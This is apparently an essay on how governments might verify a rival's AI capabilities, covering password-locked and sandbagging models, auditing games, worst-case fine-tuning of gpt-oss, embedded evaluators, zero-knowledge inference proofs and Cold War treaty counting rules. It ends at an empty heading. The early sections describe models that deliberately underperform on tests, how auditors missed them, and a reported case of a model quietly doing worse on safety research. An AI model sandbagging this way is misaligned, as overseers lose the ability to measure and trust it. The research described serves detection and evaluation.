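In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained small models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers could recognise a good answer but had only poor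 demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, unless the demonstrations were too poor.

This approach has an important weakness for the abilities governments worry about most. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write a correct demonstration of it. Reinforcement learning might still help, but only if the model sometimes produces a good answer.

UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a more realistic exercise. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the models that were hiding ability, without knowing how many there were. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team.

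In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but suspected all three honest ones, and the only model it said should be deployed was the other sandbagging model.

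One honest model was a copy of the weak model that the blue team was using for comparison, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it was 95% sure that this one was sandbagging. An intelligence agency that expected a rival to conceal its best work could easily make the same mistake.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, catching the sandbagging model it had missed and clearing one honest model. But it no longer suspected the sandbagging model it had caught before. It had run out of time before training that model on the relevant hacking task. Later analysis showed that a single demonstration would have raised the model's score by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it.

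Training was therefore much better at recovering abilities than the final score suggests. One demonstration of the right task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. These gains were hard to use as proof of concealment, because honest models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. The 35-point gain was also much larger than the 13 points the password would have unlocked, so training had probably taught the model something new. A government interested only in what a model can do could ignore concealment and use the higher score. It would still have to train on the right task, because training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model that hid only one skill.

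Two sandbagging models made from the same original model are too few to give a general success rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that underperform until given a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

A later study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods on four versions of a Mistral model. Other researchers had locked two versions with a password and two with a different kind of training. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method trains only the parts of the network whose activity is least coordinated when a model underperforms, compared with when it answers honestly.

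| Method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Other lock, base model | Other lock, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning selected parts | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

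No method was best on every model. An evaluator who used only ordinary fine-tuning would have scored the second model at 18%, although it could reach at least 52%. Prompts worked well on the models with passwords, although they had misled the blue team in the British exercise. Results also varied between runs of the same method. In another experiment with a Chinese model instructed to underperform, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 64% on MMLU over five runs, with a spread of 19 points either way.

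Evaluators should therefore try several methods several times and keep the highest score, after checking it on new questions to rule out luck.

Models can also underperform without anyone arranging it. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Meinke and colleagues in 2024, in which models deliberately did worse without explicit instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on safety research without saying so.

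### An attempt at an upper estimate

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

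OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's biological knowledge and its use of a web browser. For hacking, it trained a version on 264 challenges from public competitions.

The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, its average was similar to o3's.

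Training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Without hints, every version of the model failed every cyber range, as did o3. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four points. OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

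OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field.

This is another lower bound, since it is the best result one team achieved. It works as an upper estimate only if we assume that no likely adversary could do better than OpenAI. That assumption is reasonable for a criminal group in 2025. It is weaker for a government that can hire experts and spend far more, and it weakens over time because training methods improve and published weights cannot be recalled.

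Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have missed the model's full ability. Their training data was small and did not cover every skill, and their scaffolds were simple. They also did not restore the material on biological hazards that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, although a comparison with another OpenAI model suggested that halving some of the biology data had made little difference. OpenAI was also judging its own product, which it wanted to release.

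### When failure is good evidence

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out. A government can still make the narrower claim that an adversary with given resources probably could not get the model to do a specific task by a given date.

Such a claim needs enough attempts to support it. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts on the well-secured British network, but if the attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/12)). At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures, and the result would still apply only to the same scaffold and token budget.

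The claim also needs a margin for better elicitation. Cursor gained 25 points from further training, so a model that falls 10 points short of a danger threshold on a similar test could well cross it. A model that falls 60 points short is less likely to, especially if its score stopped rising well before the token limit and several kinds of training made little difference. Evaluators can first test their methods on models with known hidden abilities. If the methods fail to recover those abilities, failing to find an ability in a rival's model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

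The reason a model fails a test matters too. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, it was usually for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. A better scaffold or more general training might fix some of these problems. If a model has good tools and plenty of time but fails because it lacks basic knowledge of the subject, that is somewhat stronger evidence that it lacks the ability, although its owner could still teach it.

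### What a copy of the model leaves out

An evaluator who found everything the weights could do would still not know how the owner used them. In early 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor could train it on the programming sessions of Cursor's engineers. A military owner might have specialised software, records of past operations and details of an enemy's networks, none of which would come with a stolen copy of the weights. The evaluator can add substitutes for these, but would be guessing what the owner has.

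An evaluator also cannot tell from the weights how many copies of the model the owner can run. Generating a token with DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes about 98 billion operations, two for each active parameter. At 10% utilisation, a site with 100,000 H100s could therefore process about 100 million tokens per second. That is enough for roughly 90,000 attempts a day at a hacking task that takes 100 million tokens per attempt, whereas an owner with 100 H100s could make about 90. The estimate is rough because long tasks need extra computation, but the thousandfold difference comes from the number of chips. If an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the first owner would average about 90 successes a day and the second about one every 11 days.

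A copy also goes out of date. Tests of Kimi K3 could not have shown how much better Moonshot's models would be at hacking three months later, when the company had K3.1 Pro and a stronger version that it did not publish.

An evaluator can try to allow for future versions. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models spreading out of human control. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a newer OpenAI model, and considered it a low-risk improvement of that kind. METR put the newer model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the existing trend. But its judgement that the model was low-risk also depended on no important change in the model's design, the incentives in its training or what it had access to. OpenAI had shared sensitive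 information with METR for the evaluation, whereas a government with only a copy of a rival's weights would have to guess at most of these things.

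## Insiders, resident evaluators and agreed tests

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, so a rival government may be unable to get a copy of the model it most wants to test. People who work at the laboratory know how that model scored on internal tests, what the company plans to do with it, and which training runs failed.

Several cases from 2026 show that developers have models stronger than those they have released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how a group of developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in the year. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so an outsider who had tested only public models would have underestimated what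 Anthropic had. Moonshot also had an unreleased version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at writing exploits than the version the company planned to publish.

None of these cases gives the size of the gap in months, and the same delay hides more progress when models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, the models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, keeping a model internal for three months would hide as much progress as keeping one internal for six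 months did before.

### Spies and whistleblowers

An informant can report what a model can do without inferring it from chips or training compute. Internal test records are more useful than an employee's impressions because they may include the prompt, tools and token budget used for each score. But most employees see only part of the work. A network engineer may know that a large run took place but not how the model performed, and a tester may not know that a colleague is training a stronger version.

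Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but the success of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The usefulness of staff interviews depends on how well the staff can lie. An intelligence agency may be able to work without the rival's consent, but other governments will find its reports harder to check. The American official's claim about DeepSeek V4, which concerned chips, was unusual because researchers later found evidence in the published weights that supported it. Outsiders would have nothing to examine if a claim concerned the abilities of a secret model.

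A simple calculation shows how much a single report is worth. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a model that can break into well-defended networks. Its informant would report such a model 60% of the time if it existed, and 10% of the time if it did not, because of rumour or exaggeration. If the informant reports one, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

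If the rival plants false stories and the false-report rate rises to 30%, the same report raises the probability to only 33%. Silence is also weak evidence, since with the original figures it lowers the probability only from 20% to 10%.

Even genuine internal documents may not settle a question about capability. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. A spy who stole the private version would have learned more about Anthropic's uncertainty than about the actual speedup.

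Outside evaluators are another target for spies, since they may hold secrets from several developers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither incident gave the attackers sensitive information, but considers both near-misses.

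### Resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

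The arrangement is meant to let evaluators draw conclusions from information that Anthropic will not publish, such as how much compute it uses. METR had already started in August to assess Anthropic's rate of progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

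Inside information can help when tests are too easy to show a model's limits. METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities because it had too few hard tasks. Its results were consistent with the existing trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. Access can also lead evaluators to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

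Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore got METR's main conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning.

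OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

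| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November assessment) | Test scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
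| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and records of internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results for internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

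Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

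These assessments mostly concern whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. They were not designed to find the full extent of a model's capabilities, which a rival government would want to know. A rival would also learn nothing specific about internal-only models from Transluce's public report.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough even for domestic use. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed some of those ties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects instead that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so it is too early to talk of verifying them.

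### What a rival's inspectors would need

No rival state has access like METR's, and a government could not simply extend the present arrangements to foreign inspectors. OpenAI approves who enters, and both companies supply the evaluators' equipment. An inspector who suspected deception would want equipment that both governments had checked. The right of entry would also have to come from an agreement between the governments, so that a company could not withdraw it in response to unwelcome questions.

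The governments would then have to decide what the inspectors could report. Anthropic's redactions removed information that might help its competitors, but a rival's inspector would see that information. Arms control inspections have long carried a similar risk of exposing secrets. A neutral body could examine the evidence and tell both governments only its conclusions, such as whether a model had passed an agreed test. Each government would then have to trust that body's staff and its judgement.

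### Proving a test result without handing over the weights

A jointly designed test could reveal a model's score while exposing much less of the laboratory. Such a test could have four steps.

1. The developer commits to the weights. A program turns the file of weights into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, which the developer gives to the other side. It is practically impossible to recover the weights from the code or to find different weights that match it, so the developer cannot switch models later.
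2. The two sides choose the test. Each contributes tasks, and they draw the final set at random after the commitment, so the developer cannot train the model on them. They also agree on the prompt, tools, token budget and number of attempts.
3. The model takes the test in a secure computing environment. Special features of the processor keep the weights encrypted to anyone outside and sign a statement of which program ran. That program first recalculates the code from the weights and stops if it does not match the commitment.
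4. Both sides keep a signed record of the commitment, tasks, settings, answers and score. Either can check later that nobody has altered it.

The third step is the weakest because both sides must trust the processor. China and the United States might each suspect a hidden flaw in a chip made by the other. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with relying on features built into AI chips. They also describe small clusters that both sides could guard physically. Such a cluster would need few chips. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fit in the memory of 20 H100s, though it would need more chips to work on long tasks.

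A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust the developer's processor. In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other organisations released FlashProve, a prototype described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The developer commits to a model, then produces a proof for each response. Anyone can use the proof to check that the response came from that model. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the response itself reveals. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

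The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
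| Producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on ordinary processors |
| Extra computation compared with running the model normally | 72 times per chip, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

This computing overhead is manageable for a short test. If each of 1,000 questions used 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. Proving one attempt at a hacking task with a budget of 100 million tokens would take about ten and a half days at the same speed, although more chips could share the work. V4-Pro has nearly three times as many active parameters as Maverick, so its proofs would probably take longer.

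Checking a random sample would be cheaper. The developer would first commit to all its answers, and the other side would then choose 60 of them for proof. If a different model had written 5% of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

One H100 could produce those 60 proofs in less than ten minutes. Sampling works less well for long tasks, where a single answer from a stronger or weaker model can decide the result.

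FlashProve is also only partly verified. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol accepts correct proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. But the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working software match exactly, so people still have to compare them. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A fault there should not allow a false proof to pass, but it could leak information about the weights, which would be the developer's main worry.

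### Whether the tested model is the strongest

A valid proof shows that certain weights produced certain answers. The developer could still have committed to last year's model, or to one trained to do badly on the test. No proof about the tested model can show that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere.

One approach is to account for all the developer's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues divide this into checking that known data centres did only the work their owners declared and checking that there are no hidden data centres. At the site with 100,000 H100s, even with a perfect power meter and reruns of the declared work, up to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP could go unaccounted for in 90 days. That is more than eleven times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. It would be ample for extra post-training, which may be the only difference between a developer's best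 model and the one it presents for testing.

Inspectors could also check which models the company uses, since a developer with a stronger model would usually want its own staff to have it. As in Shavit's proposal, they could sample the company's chips at random, this time comparing the code for the weights on each chip with the commitment. If 1% of the chips were running an undeclared model, a sample of about 230 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those chips. The check would miss a model stored on a disk or running at another site.

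Staff could supply some of the missing evidence. Inspectors could ask named employees to state formally that they knew of no stronger model, and interview them separately. A company could then hide a stronger model only if everyone who had trained, tested or used it stayed silent. It could keep that group small by limiting access, but it would get less use from the model.

Even a true declaration goes out of date. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice the earlier rate of progress, models would improve as much in that time as they previously did in more than seven months. Governments would therefore have to repeat their tests often or agree that developers would declare each new model before using it.

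## Cold War treaties that limited what could be counted

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies could count Soviet missiles fairly reliably but had much more trouble judging how good they were. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared American estimates from the 1970s and 1980s with Soviet archives and found that the Americans knew the number of missiles well but significantly overestimated their accuracy. The two governments partly avoided this problem by writing treaties that limited things satellites could see.

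### The SS-9 and its three warheads

The SS-9, a large intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), was the Soviet missile that most worried Washington in 1969. The Soviet Union had more than 200 SS-9s and had tested the missile with three warheads. *Effect of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reports that John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, said the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1975, with 1,500 warheads. Fewer than 100 of America's 1,000 or so ICBMs might then survive an attack.

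This forecast depended on whether the SS-9 could aim its warheads separately. A simple multiple-warhead missile releases its warheads together, and they land in a pattern around one target. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) can send each warhead to a different target. If the SS-9 had MIRVs, 500 missiles could attack every American silo, and half of them twice. If it did not, and each missile could threaten only one silo, the 500 missiles could attack at most half of the silos.

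Analysts had to use the points where test warheads splashed down to judge whether the missile could aim each warhead separately. Time magazine reported that the pattern, laid over a map, matched the layout of American silos. President Nixon said the warheads' "footprints" fell in "somewhat the precise area" of the silos. This was weak evidence, because a missile that could not aim its warheads separately might also produce a regular pattern. Silos are not all the same distance apart, so an attacker would need to vary the pattern.

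The CIA disagreed with the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon was trying to persuade Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Senate narrowly approved it that August. According to a later Time article based on Nixon Library records, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew the CIA was right. The first Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs, a newer type than the SS-9, entered service in 1974. The SS-9 force never exceeded 286 missiles in the archival figures that Podvig published.

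### The accuracy of the SS-19

A similar dispute concerned the SS-19, which carried six independently aimed warheads. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half its warheads land.

| Source | Missile | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, 1974 | First Soviet missiles with MIRVs | 470 metres |
| US estimates after 1976 | The same missiles | About 400 metres |
| Soviet archives | Original SS-19 | 650 metres |
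| US estimate after tests began in 1977 | Improved versions, including the SS-19 | 220 to 280 metres |
| CIA estimate, 1985 | SS-19 | About 400 metres |
| Soviet archives | Improved SS-19 | 350 to 430 metres |

In 1985 the CIA increased its estimate of the radius by more than a third, as Gordon reported in *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19*. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency did not accept the change. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985), the agencies generally used the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. The archives suggest that the CIA's new figure was about right.

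The difference was important because a missile silo is a small, hardened target. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance C of the target, a standard approximation is:

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres. At a C of 250 metres, one warhead has a 63% chance of destroying the silo and two have an 86% chance. At a C of 400 metres, the chances are 32% and 54%. If the Soviet Union fired two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 140 silos would survive at a C of 250 metres and about 460 at 400 metres, although the number of Soviet missiles would be the same.

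The mistaken estimate supported the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American ICBMs. The Pentagon used that threat to argue for a new missile, the MX. Gordon reports that the estimate also made the Carter administration more willing to accept an overall limit on land-based missiles with multiple warheads. American negotiators had previously concentrated on the larger SS-18.

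### Counting launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. A silo takes a long time to build, stays in one place and is visible to satellites. A missile without a launcher can be hidden in a warehouse, but is much less useful in a war.

SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so both governments could add warheads without adding launchers. Podvig's figures show 1,416 modern Soviet ICBMs in both 1976 and 1979, but the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s.

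The next agreement, SALT II, set a separate ceiling of 1,320 for missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. A satellite could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and an American negotiating paper, *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), still listed MIRV verification among the unresolved issues. The final *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) used a counting rule with two parts:

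1. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs.
2. If a type of launcher had been tested with such a missile, or had ever held or fired one, every launcher of that type counted too, apart from those for tests and training.

The rule relied on missile tests and silo design, which were easier to observe, in place of a fact that satellites could not see. By design, it miscounted some missiles. In 1979, for example, the Soviet Union had 30 SS-18s that each carried one very large warhead, and all of them counted as having MIRVs.

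The rule was contentious at two missile fields in Ukraine, near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Both held SS-19s and older SS-11s, which did not have MIRVs, in silos that looked much alike from above. Soviet negotiators wanted to count only the SS-19 silos. The Americans wanted to count them all, because they could not be sure which missile was in which silo. The treaty counted every ICBM launcher in both areas, as the Americans wanted. It also required any launchers built or converted later to have visible differences that showed whether they were for missiles with MIRVs.

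Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985) estimated that the Soviet Union could stay within SALT II's numerical limits while increasing its warheads from just over 9,000 to more than 12,000 by 1990. It also judged that some Soviet missiles carried more warheads than they had ever carried in flight tests. Counting warheads from flight tests could therefore miss a significant number.

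### Functionally related observable differences

Bombers raised another problem because an air force can use the same type of aircraft for several jobs. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. The other country had to be able to check these features with its own satellites and other intelligence tools.

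The absence of a bomb bay would qualify, but a different coat of paint would not, because paint has no effect on what an aircraft can carry. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

The treaty made some exceptions. Any external difference was enough to separate existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not. The two governments also agreed not to count the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a Soviet bomber.

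### What an AI equivalent would look like

An AI treaty could use a similar counting rule for data centres. If a developer had done a large training run in one design of data centre, every data centre of that design would count as a training site, whatever its chips were doing. Inspectors would no longer have to tell training from inference. A limit on training compute would also be a counting rule, since it would treat all models above the limit alike.

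A data centre's internal network could provide a functionally related difference. A site that connects its chips only in small groups could still serve customers but would be poorly suited to large training runs. But satellites cannot see cables inside a building, and the owner could add more after an inspection. Distributed training also reduces the network traffic a run needs.

The analogy is weaker for the models themselves, because a developer can test a model without anything leaving the building. A country that wanted a reliable missile had to test it in flight, where the other side could watch. Podvig notes that the SS-19's improvements were mostly to its guidance system and the part that released the warheads, so they were hardly visible from outside. The Americans learned of them from flight tests.

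Software can also change much faster than a missile force. Further training can make a model much better at a task within a few months, as it did with Kimi K3, and need not involve new buildings.

Missiles and models also differ in how quickly extra ones can be put to use. According to the 1985 American estimate, the Soviet Union could reload its silos with only a small portion of its spare missiles, and doing so would take weeks or months (the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could reload many more). A developer can copy a model in the time it takes to copy a file and run the copy as soon as chips are free. The chip is the closest equivalent to a launcher, because the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. As with launchers under SALT I, a limit on chips would not stop each chip from running a more capable model.

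### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors could look inside silos and data centres, but governments have rarely allowed it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that would help the other side in a war or an arms race.

They describe a deal between a state that might secretly arm and a state that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the first state will comply if

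[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the cheater gains if the attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

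If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 20%, the deal needs a detection rate of at least 62.5%. If λ rises to 25% because the state can arm more quickly, the required rate rises to 87%. Suppose that monitoring that detects more than 75% of attempts would reveal so many military secrets that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible when λ is 20% but not when it is 25%.

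A state with good enough intelligence tools of its own does not need inspections, so the trade-off does not arise. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited large warships in the 1920s and 1930s but not air or land forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain opposed inspections because it feared exposing how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

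The trade-off was especially severe in Iraq. Inspectors looking for banned weapons in the 1990s needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

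Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

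These cases show that the trade-off has blocked agreements in very different settings, but they do not show how often it is the deciding factor. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty at home mainly because the trade-off keeps its inspections too weak to reassure them. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that changes of leadership and social unrest can also make agreements possible.

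### Technologies with civilian uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that make the trade-off worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because it can reveal secrets about many other things.

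They applied these ideas to 24 military technologies:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | ICBMs from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

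Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The two papers differ on why SALT I succeeded after the superpowers had failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman say that satellites had become good enough to verify a limit. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Americans had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but had trouble telling space rockets from missiles, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Better satellites and the clearer difference between rockets and missiles probably both helped.

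Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because any sign of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code and AI is likely to spread through both armed forces and the economy. They make this prediction in their conclusion and did not study military AI as a case. They also excluded microprocessors because a chip is only a component of a weapon, so they did not test whether governments could limit AI chips.

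### Applying the theories to chips and weights

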